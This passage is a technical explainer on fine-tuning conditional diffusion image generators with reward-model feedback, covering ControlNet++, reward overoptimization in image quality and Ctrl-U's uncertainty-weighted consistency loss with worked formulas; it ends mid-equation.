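# Uncertainty-aware reward models for conditional image generation

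## How an image generator is fine-tuned on another network's feedback

Conditional image generation produces an image that fits a given input, called the condition. The condition can be a text prompt, an edge drawing, a segmentation mask (a map that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or sky), or a depth map (a record of how far each point lies from the camera). A generator first learns from a large collection of images. Developers then often fine-tune it, or train it further, using a second network, the reward model, to score the images it generates. If the score closely reflects what people want, the generator gets better at following its condition or at making pictures that people like.

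The reward model is also a trained network, and it makes mistakes, especially on images unlike those in its training data. Fine-tuning treats wrong scores the same as correct ones, so the generator learns from both. Uncertainty-aware methods estimate how unreliable each piece of feedback is and reduce the influence of feedback that seems unreliable.

### Noise, latents and the one-step estimate

The generators in question are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the formulation that the later methods build on. Write $z_0$ for a clean image and $\varepsilon$ for an array of the same size, filled with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The noisy image at timestep $t$ is then

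$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule and falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so a higher timestep means a noisier image. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 timesteps. Step $s$ multiplies $\bar\alpha$ by $1-\beta_s$, with $\beta_s$ rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The formula gives the noisy image at any timestep directly, without running through the earlier ones, and this makes training cheap: draw an image, a timestep and some noise, mix them, and have a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ predict the noise from the mixture. The loss is the squared error of that prediction,

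$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\rVert^2\right].$$

Theory supplied a version of this loss with a different weight for each timestep. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights because the pictures came out better. On CIFAR10, a standard set of tiny photographs, the FID fell from 13.51 to 3.17. (FID measures the distance between the feature statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better.)

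To generate, the network runs from the highest timestep down to the lowest, and a little of the predicted noise comes off at each step. That takes many passes. A single pass already yields a guess at the final image, though, and this guess matters a good deal for reward fine-tuning. To get it, solve the noising formula for $z_0$: subtract the noise term, then divide by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. Nobody knows the true noise at generation time, so the network's prediction takes its place:

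$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

If one value in the image is $z_0 = 0.8$, the noise draw is $\varepsilon = -0.5$, and the timestep has $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$ (number 207 in Ho and colleagues' schedule), the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so $z_t = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times (-0.5) = 0.34$. A network that predicts the noise perfectly gives an estimate of $(0.34 + 0.30)/0.8 = 0.8$, the original value. If it predicts $-0.4$ instead, the estimate is $(0.34 + 0.24)/0.8 = 0.725$, so an error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.075 in the image. In general, the formula multiplies the noise error by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$. This factor is 0.75 here but 4.9 at timestep 563, where $\bar\alpha_t$ has dropped to 0.04 and the same noise error becomes an error of 0.49 in the image.

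That comparison is a little unfair to high timesteps, because noise is easier to predict when the input is nearly all noise. A more basic problem is that many different clean images could have produced the same very noisy one. In the ideal case, the one-step estimate is the average of these images, so it is blurry. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write it as the expected clean image given the noisy one in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. In a related check, Ho and colleagues generated several clean images from one frozen noisy image. The results shared everything except fine detail when the timestep was small, but only coarse features when it was large. A reward model trained on sharp photographs therefore receives rather unfamiliar inputs when the one-step estimate comes from a high timestep.

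So far $z_0$ has stood for an image, but in many systems it is a compressed version of one. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ that maps an image $x$ to a smaller array, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ that maps it back. In Stable Diffusion, the large public model of this type, 512 × 512 pixels become a 64 × 64 grid. All the noising and denoising happens on the small grid, which saves a great deal of computation, and one pass through the decoder then produces pixels. *PiD* (2026), a paper on better decoders, notes that several autoregressive generators, a rival family to diffusion models, still rely on the same kind of autoencoder. Because reward models take pixels, reward fine-tuning has to pass the one-step estimate through the decoder, $\hat x_0 = \mathcal{D}(\hat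 z_0)$, before scoring it.

A text prompt reaches the network through attention layers and fixes what the picture contains, but it is a poor way to specify a layout. ControlNet, the work of Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, adds a path for conditions in image form. Datasets that pair images with, say, body poses usually hold about 100,000 examples, some 50,000 times fewer than the data behind Stable Diffusion, and retraining the whole model on so little invites overfitting and forgetting. ControlNet therefore freezes the original weights and makes a trainable copy of the model's encoding half. The condition $c$ enters the copy, and the copy's output flows back into the frozen model, in each case through a "zero convolution", a small layer $\mathcal{Z}$ whose weights all start at zero. For a block $\mathcal{F}$ with frozen weights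 $\Theta$ and copied weights $\Theta_c$, the new output is

$$y_c = \mathcal{F}(x;\Theta) + \mathcal{Z}\big(\mathcal{F}(x + \mathcal{Z}(c);\Theta_c)\big),$$

where $x$ is the block's input and the two zero convolutions have separate weights. At the start both are zero, so $y_c$ equals the original output and training begins from an undamaged model. In Zhang and colleagues' test this cost about 23% more memory and 34% more time per training step than optimizing Stable Diffusion without it. The design is still in service; *Text2Thermal* (2026) uses it to lay out synthetic thermal images. But the training loss is the old noise-prediction loss with $c$ as an additional input. It compares noise with noise. No term in it checks whether the finished picture has the layout that the mask or depth map asked for.

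### What a reward model returns

One of the two main kinds of reward model uses a perception network to check an image against the requested condition. The network extracts a segmentation mask, an edge drawing or a depth map from the image. *ControlNet++* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned such networks into reward models by comparing the extracted condition with the requested one. The consistency loss, $\mathcal{L}(c, \mathbb{D}(\hat x_0))$, measures the difference, where $c$ is the requested condition, $\mathbb{D}$ is the perception network and $\hat x_0$ is the image. For masks, $\mathcal{L}$ is a per-pixel classification loss, which is high wherever $\mathbb{D}$ gives the requested class a low probability.

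A preference model takes an image and its prompt and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the image. ImageReward and HPSv3 are examples, and both learned from finite sets of human preferences. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these models from "rule-based" rewards, in which an object detector counts things in the picture or a text reader checks whether a sign has the right letters. Rule-based rewards are closer to the perception networks because they test a specific attribute and ignore the rest of the image.

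Li and colleagues argue that following a condition is a more objective goal than pleasing people, and that feedback from a ready-made network is cheaper than human ratings. Both points are fair, but even with an objective goal, the network can predict the mask wrongly from the image, and the loss then pushes the generator to change something that was right. Unlike a preference model, whose errors apply to the whole picture, a segmentation network can be wrong about one corner and right about everything else, so uncertainty can be estimated at each pixel.

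### Getting the reward into the generator's weights

The direct method is to pass the reward's gradient back into the generator. This gradient gives the direction in which each pixel of the generated image would have to change for the reward to rise. Backpropagation carries it through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Uehara and colleagues recommend this method for its simplicity and speed when a differentiable reward model is already available. However, it needs a lot of memory. Li and colleagues estimate that a single denoising step of ControlNet takes about 6.8 GB, including everything backpropagation has to store, so a full 50-step generation would need roughly 340 GB for one image. One remedy is to send the gradient through only the last few steps. ControlNet++ goes further and uses only the one-step estimate.

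Policy-gradient reinforcement learning fine-tunes the generator without differentiating the reward. It treats denoising as a series of decisions. The state is the current noisy image with its condition and timestep, the action is choosing the next, slightly cleaner image, and the only reward comes when the image is finished. The generator produces a batch of images, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the steps that led to high scores more likely and the others less likely. Since the reward model only has to return a number, it can be a black box, such as a text reader or a physics simulation. Uehara and colleagues describe proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm of this type, as stable and say it uses little memory but is slower than backpropagation.

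"High" needs a baseline. He and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where the baseline comes from siblings: the generator makes $G$ images for the same prompt, and image $i$ with reward $R_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Subtracting the mean, 0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.224, gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. For each denoising step, the update multiplies the image's advantage by a ratio: the step's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the image. The update clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1 to limit how much it changes the weights.

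Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify errors in the reward model. Four images that score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get the same advantages as the four above. If those small gaps are only reward-model error, training still updates the generator as strongly as it would for larger gaps, but in a meaningless direction.

### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Both routes raise the proxy reward, the score that training actually optimizes, and people want something else, true quality. Reward hacking, or reward overoptimization, is fine-tuning that raises the proxy while true quality falls. He and colleagues adopt a formal definition from earlier work. Let $J(\pi, R)$ be the average reward $R$ over images from generator $\pi$, let $\tilde R$ be the proxy, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a reference generator, usually the model before fine-tuning. The proxy is hackable if

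$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad\text{for some}\quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde R).$$

A proxy is hackable if at least one generator that is perfect by the proxy has lower true quality than the model it started from. The definition concerns the end point of optimization, so a hackable proxy can still improve the generator in a short training run. Nobody can compute true quality, so in practice researchers look at scores that were not used in training, or ask people. In a typical case from He and colleagues' paper, the reward was a text reader and the prompt was for a shop front with a word on it. Training on that reward produced unrealistic, noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds, because the reader scores only the letters and not the rest of the scene.

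The usual restraint is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalized objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the noise schedule). For a diffusion model the penalty is easy to calculate. Each denoising step is a normal distribution, the fine-tuned and the reference model use the same variance, and the KL divergence between two such steps is the squared distance between their means over twice that variance. Training adds this up over the steps.

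The objective has a known optimum, $p^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(\tilde R(x)/\beta)$. For two images that the reference model produces equally often, He and colleagues derive the ratio of their frequencies after fine-tuning:

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(x_1)-\tilde R(x_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

The formula shows how errors in the reward model affect the generator. If the reward model overrates one of two equally good images by 0.3, the fully optimized generator with $\beta = 0.1$ makes that image $e^{3} \approx 20$ times as often as the other. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is only 1.35. But a real advantage of 0.3 also shrinks to a factor of 1.35, because the same $\beta$ applies to every image, whether or not its score is accurate. Strengthening the penalty to suppress errors therefore also gives up real improvement. An estimate of which scores to trust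 would offer a way around this tradeoff.

### Estimating how unreliable a prediction is

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) brought the statistical distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into computer vision. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a photograph of a featureless wall gives few clues to how far away the wall is, and more training photographs would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more of the right data removes it. In the paper's depth experiments, aleatoric uncertainty was high on reflective surfaces, at object borders and far from the camera, and epistemic uncertainty was high on people, who were rare in the training images.

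To capture the aleatoric kind, a network can predict its own variance. Next to its prediction $\hat y$ it outputs a second number, $\sigma^2$, and trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 ,$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. No one has to label the training data with uncertainties. The first term divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so difficult or mislabelled examples count for less. On its own that term would be useless, because the network could drive it to zero by predicting an enormous variance everywhere, with no need to get anything right.

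The logarithm stops the network from minimizing its loss by predicting an arbitrarily large variance. Suppose the squared error is 4. A variance of 1 gives a loss of $2 + 0 = 2$, and a variance of 4 gives $0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19$. At a variance of 100, the first term almost vanishes, but the second grows to 2.30, for a total of 2.32. At a million the total is 6.9, and it keeps rising without limit. Too small a variance also raises the loss, since 0.25 gives $8 - 0.69 = 7.31$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero shows that the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2 = \lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2$, the squared error itself. The network cannot look up that error for a new image, so it learns to predict how large the error tends to be on similar inputs. Kendall and Gal had the network output $\log\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$, which rules out division by zero, and their experiments used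 absolute errors, which usually worked better than squared ones.

Epistemic uncertainty calls for several predictions of the same thing. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained $M$ networks, five by default, on the same data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and in the order of the examples. Where data was plentiful they tend to agree; away from it, little holds them together. If network $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\mu_*$ is the average of the means, the variance of the ensemble is

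$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 .$$

The first sum is the average noise that the networks predict, and the second is their disagreement. Many people skip the predicted variances and use the disagreement alone. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this worked worse than learning the variance on a toy curve with 20 training points. Their result is relevant here because when preference models each return only a score, disagreement is the only one of the two terms that can be computed. However, a test on one curve does not settle how well disagreement alone works on images.

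Dropout, which switches off a random part of a network at each training step, can also be used at test time to get several predictions from a single network. Kendall and Gal left it on after training, ran every image through the network 50 times and took the spread of the outputs as epistemic uncertainty. This needs no additional training, but it can be slow. Their network processed an image in 150 milliseconds, and taking 50 samples often made it 50 times slower, or about 7.5 seconds per image. Predicting a variance adds almost nothing to the running time. Fine-tuning involves scoring thousands of images, so running time matters a lot when choosing an uncertainty signal, and Ctrl-U, a method from 2025, uses only the disagreement between two predictions.

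To guard against reward hacking, an uncertainty signal should rise on unfamiliar images, because fine-tuning tends to lead the generator toward them. Kendall and Gal tested for this by training a depth network on the Make3D dataset and running it on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. Epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87, while aleatoric variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461. They concluded that aleatoric uncertainty cannot identify inputs outside the training data. Their segmentation results are less clear. When a network trained on street scenes was run on indoor ones, the epistemic measure grew almost ninefold, but the aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. They also found that when a network models only one of the two kinds of uncertainty, its estimate partly compensates for the missing one. A predicted variance may therefore give some warning about unfamiliar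 images, though on this evidence a much weaker one than disagreement does.

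## ControlNet++: feedback taken at face value, and where it is wrong

ControlNet's training loss compares predicted noise with true noise and does not check the finished picture against the mask or depth map. ControlNet++, which Li and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, adds that check using a reward model. It gives every output of the reward model full weight, reliable or not, yet its images still followed the condition better than ControlNet's in all six of the paper's tests.

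### One training step

Each training example is a photograph with a caption and a condition that belongs to it. In ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, the condition is a segmentation mask drawn by people. A training step then goes like this:

1. Encode the photograph as a latent and add noise for a randomly drawn timestep $t$.
2. Run Stable Diffusion with ControlNet once on the noisy latent, the caption and the condition $c$, to predict the noise.
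3. Compute the one-step estimate from that prediction and decode it into an image $\hat x_0$.
4. Run the frozen reward model $\mathbb{D}$ on $\hat x_0$ to extract a condition $\hat c$.
5. Compare $\hat c$ with $c$, and backpropagate the difference through the reward model, the decoder and the denoising pass into ControlNet's weights. Nothing else changes.

The photograph fits its condition from the start. Adding noise damages the fit, and the generator has to use the condition to restore it.

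Starting from pure noise would be closer to how people use the generator, but backpropagating through all 50 steps would take 340 GB of memory. Gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them, reduces the memory needed but not the time. The one-step version needs only a single pass, which the noise-prediction loss already requires.

In exchange, the estimate is only accurate when there is little noise. Li and colleagues therefore apply the consistency loss only up to timestep 200 of 1,000:

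$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \begin{cases}\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(c,\mathbb{D}(\hat x_0)) & \text{if } t \le 200,\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, the factor that multiplies errors in the predicted noise rises from 0.72 at timestep 200 to 2.0 at timestep 400.

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 for masks and depth maps, 1 for Canny and HED edge maps, and 10 for line art. The noise-prediction loss is kept at every timestep because images were badly distorted when the consistency loss was used alone. Its role is similar to the KL penalty's, since it keeps pulling the generator toward real photographs whatever the reward model returns.

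Li and colleagues first fine-tuned ControlNet until it stopped improving, then trained it with the reward for 10,000 iterations at a batch size of 256. ADE20K has 20,210 training photographs, so each one was used about 127 times. A mistake that the reward model makes consistently on one photograph is therefore repeated many times during training.

### What the feedback achieved

To measure how well an image follows its condition, Li and colleagues extract the condition from the generated image and compare it with the input condition. They use mIoU for masks, root mean squared error (RMSE, lower is better) for depth, structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) for soft edges, and the F1 score for hard edges.

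| Condition | Measure | ControlNet | ControlNet++ | FID, before and after | Network that measures the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, ADE20K | mIoU | 32.55 | 43.64 | 33.28 → 29.49 | different from the reward model |
| Mask, COCO-Stuff | mIoU | 27.46 | 34.56 | 21.33 → 19.29 | different |
| Depth map | RMSE | 35.90 | 28.32 | 17.76 → 16.66 | larger model of the same family |
| Line art | SSIM | 0.7054 | 0.8399 | 17.44 → 13.88 | same as the reward model |
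| HED edges | SSIM | 0.7621 | 0.8097 | 15.41 → 15.01 | same |
| Canny edges | F1 | 34.65 | 37.04 | 14.73 → 18.23 | same |

The gains are 11.09 points of mIoU on ADE20K, 0.1345 of SSIM on line art and 7.58 points of RMSE on depth. The abstract prints these absolute differences with percent signs, but the relative gain on ADE20K is 34%. FID improved for every condition except Canny edges, where it got clearly worse.

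The last column affects how much weight each result deserves. For masks, the reward model was UperNet-R50 and the evaluator was Mask2Former, a stronger segmentation network. Li and colleagues chose different networks to check whether the generator had really improved or had only adapted to the reward model. They could not do this for edges, so the impressive-looking line-art gain may come from adaptation.

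Depth falls somewhere in between. *Heeding the Inner Voice* (Konovalova, Idrisov et al., 2025) applied the same kind of reward to FLUX.1, a newer generator, using a depth network from the DPT family. The reward cut RMSE from 33.1 to 29.2 when measured with another DPT network, but only from 33.9 to 32.4 when the same images were measured with Depth Anything V2, an unrelated depth network. So well over half of the gain depended on measuring it with a network from the same family as the reward model. This result comes from one generator and a short training run, but it is a good reason to discount the 7.58 points.

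Konovalova and colleagues also retrained ControlNet++. On ADE20K it reached 38.08 mIoU, compared with 32.60 for ControlNet. This gain is about half the published one. They trained with the reward for 5,000 iterations instead of 10,000, which may account for some of the shortfall.

The best evidence that the segmentation gain is real is a human study. Twenty annotators picked the image that best matched its mask, choosing ControlNet++ 76.8% of the time, ControlNet 16.7%, and each of two other methods less often. The four methods were nearly tied on image quality. Li and colleagues also trained a small segmentation network from scratch on generated images, using the requested masks as labels, so any image that strayed from its mask was a mislabelled example. The network trained on ControlNet++ images scored 1.19 mIoU points higher than the one trained on ControlNet images.

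### Beyond timestep 200

An image's layout forms early in generation, at high timesteps, where ControlNet++ gives no feedback. Li and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to these timesteps by switching between ControlNet and ControlNet++ at the threshold. Using ControlNet for the noisier part and ControlNet++ for the rest gave an mIoU of 38.03, while the reverse gave 41.46. Most of the gain therefore appears in steps that never received the reward, presumably because all timesteps share the same weights.

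Konovalova and colleagues tried the obvious extension, which is to apply the reward at higher timesteps as well. They trained depth-conditioned ControlNets under identical settings and changed only the range:

| Reward applied up to timestep | RMSE | FID |
|---|---|---|
| no reward | 33.95 | 18.61 |
| 200 | 29.66 | 18.51 |
| 400 | 27.63 | 18.59 |
| 920 | 25.70 | 22.43 |

The measured fit to the depth map keeps improving as the timestep increases. The pictures stay good up to timestep 400, but at 920 they contain stray lines and ragged edges, and FID rises by almost 4 points. This looks a lot like reward hacking. It also means that a falling RMSE doesn't prove the feedback was right.

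### A reward model that misses half the overlap

UperNet-R50 reaches only 42.05 mIoU on real ADE20K photographs. The overlap for a class is the number of pixels that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the number that either covers, and mIoU averages this over classes, giving each the same weight whatever its size. The score therefore doesn't mean that 58% of the pixels are wrong. If an image has 900 pixels of wall and 100 of lamp, and a network labels everything as wall, the overlap is 0.9 for wall and 0 for lamp. The mIoU is then 45, even though 90% of the pixels are right.

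The consistency loss is computed per pixel, so errors on small objects affect it less than they affect mIoU. But the more confidently the reward model rejects a correctly generated pixel, the harder the loss pushes the generator to change it. Suppose the generated image has a good lamp where the mask specifies one, but the reward model gives "lamp" a probability of 0.05 there. The loss at such a pixel is $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$, compared with 0.105 at a pixel where the reward model gives the requested class a probability of 0.9. The gradient with respect to the class score is $p - 1$ in both cases, so its magnitude is 9.5 times as large at the mislabelled lamp pixel.

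Some of this pressure is harmless or even useful. Making the lamp easier to recognize may make it a better lamp, and random errors, unlike consistent ones, partly cancel over 2.56 million training examples. This is probably how a network with only 42.05 mIoU can improve a generator.

Li and colleagues tried three reward models of different strength, and the results suggest that the reward models' errors do reach the generator. Without a reward, the generator scored 32.55. UperNet-R50 raised that to 43.64, and a network with 39.91 mIoU on real photographs raised it to 40.44. The weakest, with 34.02 mIoU on real photographs, lowered it to 31.96. Three networks with different architectures can't establish how the gain depends on the reward model's accuracy, but they do show that feedback from a pretrained segmentation network doesn't always improve the generator.

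Even images that matched their input masks perfectly would not score 100 on this test. Li and colleagues report that real photographs score 50.7 under the same Mask2Former evaluation, though elsewhere they give the network's mIoU as 56.01. ControlNet++ therefore has about 7 points left to gain, rather than the 56 that separate it from 100.

### One bedroom at rising noise levels

In *Ctrl-U*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that the reward model does worse on the images it scores during fine-tuning than on ordinary photographs. Their opening figure uses one test photograph of a bedroom and its mask. They add noise to the photograph, recover an image, run the reward model on it and plot the error, $1 - \text{mIoU}$, against the timestep. The error is above zero at timestep 0 and grows as the noise increases.

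Ctrl-U argues that the recovered images still match the layout and that the reward model is wrong. It attributes the error at timestep 0 to compression, and the increase at higher timesteps to the reward model never having seen such images in training. To correct for this, Ctrl-U gives less weight to feedback when two predictions disagree.

The evidence does not establish that compression causes the error at timestep 0. UperNet-R50 makes many mistakes even on unencoded photographs, so some error is expected. Attributing it to compression would require showing that the reward model's error is smaller on the original photograph, and the paper's discussion does not report that error. Compression may well contribute, since Stable Diffusion's latent has only one cell for each 8 × 8 block of pixels, which is coarse for small objects such as a distant clock or bottle.

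This bedroom is also a severe test because its mask has 28 classes, many of them small objects such as a vase, a book and a pillow. If the error averages over those classes, losing one entirely adds 3.6 points, even if it covers only a few pixels. The error curve could therefore climb steeply while the pixel loss, which trains the generator, changes much less.

Because the curve comes from a test photograph, it may start too high to represent training. Fine-tuning uses ADE20K's training photographs, and UperNet-R50 presumably learned from the same ones, so its ordinary errors on them are likely to be smaller than on a new photograph of a bedroom. Edge and depth conditions are different because networks or algorithms produced them. If the line detector that produced the condition is also the reward model, it agrees with the condition perfectly on the original photograph, and any error must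 come from later changes to the image.

### Blur, unfamiliar images and real departures from the mask

The rise in loss with noise has at least three possible causes, which call for different responses. The first is that the one-step estimate averages clean images, so an object whose position differs among them blurs into the background, and no segmentation network could recover it. The second is that the object's texture is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, although a person could still recognize the object. Training the reward model on such images would help. The feedback is unreliable in these first two cases. The third is that the generator has put a cabinet where the mask specifies a curtain, in which case the high loss is correct.

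Konovalova and colleagues have the most useful evidence on this, although it concerns depth. For images from plain Stable Diffusion, they compared the depth map extracted from each one-step estimate with the depth map of the finished image. Using the generator's own output as the reference, rather than what a user requested, avoids part of the problem. The error rose sharply at high timesteps, and the one-step images were visibly blurred from about timestep 400. They also trained a small network to predict depth from the diffusion model's internal features, and its predictions stayed closer to the final depth at high timesteps. The generator's features therefore already contained layout information at timesteps where the depth network could not extract it from the blurred image.

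That supports Ctrl-U's interpretation at high noise, with some reservations. The small network was trained on noisy timesteps and the depth network was not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of blur from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The reference depth is itself a network's output. Most of the evidence for bad feedback comes from timesteps above 200, where ControlNet++ switches the feedback off.

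There is also a reasonable case that the image is at fault. *FreeMask* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) generated images from ADE20K masks to train segmentation networks. It used almost the same signal as ControlNet++, comparing the requested mask with the predictions of a segmentation network trained on real photographs and computing the loss at each pixel. It treats a high loss as a generator failure and discards any pixel whose loss exceeds the average for its class by a set factor. With this filter, and with more images for difficult masks, a network trained only on synthetic images reached 48.3 mIoU on real ones, against 48.5 for a network trained on real photographs. If the discarded pixels had mostly been correct but difficult, removing them should have hurt performance. *FreeMask* also shows generated regions that visibly do not match their masks. *Task-Conditioned Detail Allocation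 for Synthetic Segmentation Data* (2026) still describes the filter as one for "incorrectly synthesized regions".

Yet Yang and colleagues reject predicted masks as training labels for synthetic images, because these images differ from real ones and nobody can guarantee that a segmentation network's predictions on them are right. The same concern applies to their filter.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the images are generated differently. *FreeMask* generates an image from a mask without a starting photograph, so large layout errors are possible. Zhang and colleagues start from a photograph that already fits the mask. At a low timestep, most of the photograph survives the noise, so a bed can't move far. At a high timestep, little of the photograph survives, and the image may depart from the mask. The rising curve in the Ctrl-U figure could therefore reflect reward-model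 error at low timesteps and an increasing share of generator error at higher ones. If so, a method that discounts all feedback at high timesteps would also discount feedback that correctly identifies generator errors.

Human labels on the regenerated images would show whether the generator or the reward model is wrong. Annotators would draw a mask on each image without seeing the requested one. The difference between their mask and the requested mask is the generator's error, and the difference between their mask and the reward model's output is the reward model's error. Testing for the other causes requires more versions of each image: the original photograph for ordinary errors, a copy passed through the encoder and decoder without noise for compression, and a sharp image made by denoising the same noisy latent over many steps for blur. The sharp image needs its own human mask because the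 layout may shift during denoising. A second annotator would show where people also cannot tell what a blurred patch is.

This study could be small. Regenerating fifty photographs at four noise levels would give 200 images, and annotators could save time by judging only the regions where the reward model's output differs from the requested mask. For each region, they would record whether the requested mask is right, the reward model is right, or the image is too unclear to tell.

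## Ctrl-U: weighting feedback by the disagreement between two predictions

Nobody can label the millions of images that a reward model scores during fine-tuning, so a training method has to detect unreliable feedback without labels. Ctrl-U, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, does this by running the ControlNet++ training step twice on the same photograph. Both generated images should fit the same mask, so the reward model should extract roughly the same mask from each. Ctrl-U gives the feedback less weight where the two extracted masks differ.

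### One training step, run twice

Each example is again a photograph with a caption and a condition $c$. The step then goes like this:

1. Encode the photograph as a latent $z_0$.
2. Choose two neighboring timesteps, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and make a noisy latent for each.
3. Run the generator on both noisy latents with the same caption and condition, compute the one-step estimates and decode them into two images.
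4. Run the frozen reward model on both images to extract the conditions $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$.
5. At every pixel, compute the disagreement $U$ between $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$, and the consistency loss of each one against $c$.
6. Reduce the consistency losses according to $U$, add the noise-prediction losses from both passes, and update ControlNet's weights.

With a separate noise draw for each pass, the two noisy latents are

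$$z_1 = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t_1}}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t_1}}\,\varepsilon_1, \qquad z_2 = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t_2}}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t_2}}\,\varepsilon_2 .$$

The paper's formula uses the same $\varepsilon$ in both places, but its text describes the noise as resampled. The difference matters a lot because the chosen timesteps are only one apart. Under Ho and colleagues' schedule, going from timestep 200 to 201 changes the factor on the photograph from 0.812 to 0.810 and the factor on the noise from 0.584 to 0.586. If the latents shared their noise, they would typically differ by about 0.003 per value, for latent values of typical size 1. With separate draws, the typical difference is 0.83, so almost all the variation between the two images comes from the noise.

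This makes one of the paper's reasons for its design hard to accept as stated. Zhang and colleagues argue that equal timesteps would make the two images too similar to test the reward model properly, so they use different ones. But a gap of one timestep adds almost nothing to the difference between the images. Although they report better results with that gap than with none, diversity is unlikely to be the explanation.

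Running everything twice roughly doubles the training computation per photograph, because backpropagation has to go through two denoising passes, two decodings and two runs of the reward model. But the method adds no weights to the generator, and the trained generator is as fast as before.

### From disagreement to a weight

For a segmentation mask, the reward model returns a probability for every class at every pixel. Ctrl-U compares the two sets of probabilities using the KL divergence. At one pixel, with $k$ running over the classes,

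$$U_1 = \sum_k \hat c_{1,k}\,\ln\frac{\hat c_{1,k}}{\hat c_{2,k}}, \qquad U_2 = \sum_k \hat c_{2,k}\,\ln\frac{\hat c_{2,k}}{\hat c_{1,k}} .$$

Both are zero when the predictions are identical, and neither has an upper limit. They usually differ slightly, so the two images can get different weights at the same pixel. Edge drawings and depth maps have a single value at each pixel instead of a set of probabilities, so Ctrl-U uses the absolute difference, $U_1 = U_2 = |\hat c_1 - \hat c_2|$.

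The loss for image $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}^u_i = \frac{\mathcal{L}^c_i}{\exp(U_i)} + \lambda\,U_i ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}^c_i$ is the consistency loss, which for a mask is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the requested class. Dividing by $\exp(U)$ is the same as multiplying by a weight of $e^{-U}$. The weight is 1 when the predictions agree, falls to a half at $U = 0.69$ and to 0.05 at $U = 3$. The term $\lambda U$ makes disagreement itself costly. Without it, training could shrink the consistency loss by raising the disagreement everywhere. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.

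The same formula probably reduces the weight much less for depth maps and edges. If their values run from 0 to 1, $U$ cannot exceed 1, and the weight never falls below 0.37. If two depth predictions differ by a tenth of that range, the weight is still 0.90.

The total loss combines both passes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{noise},1} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{noise},2} + \mu\,(\mathcal{L}^u_1 + \mathcal{L}^u_2),$$

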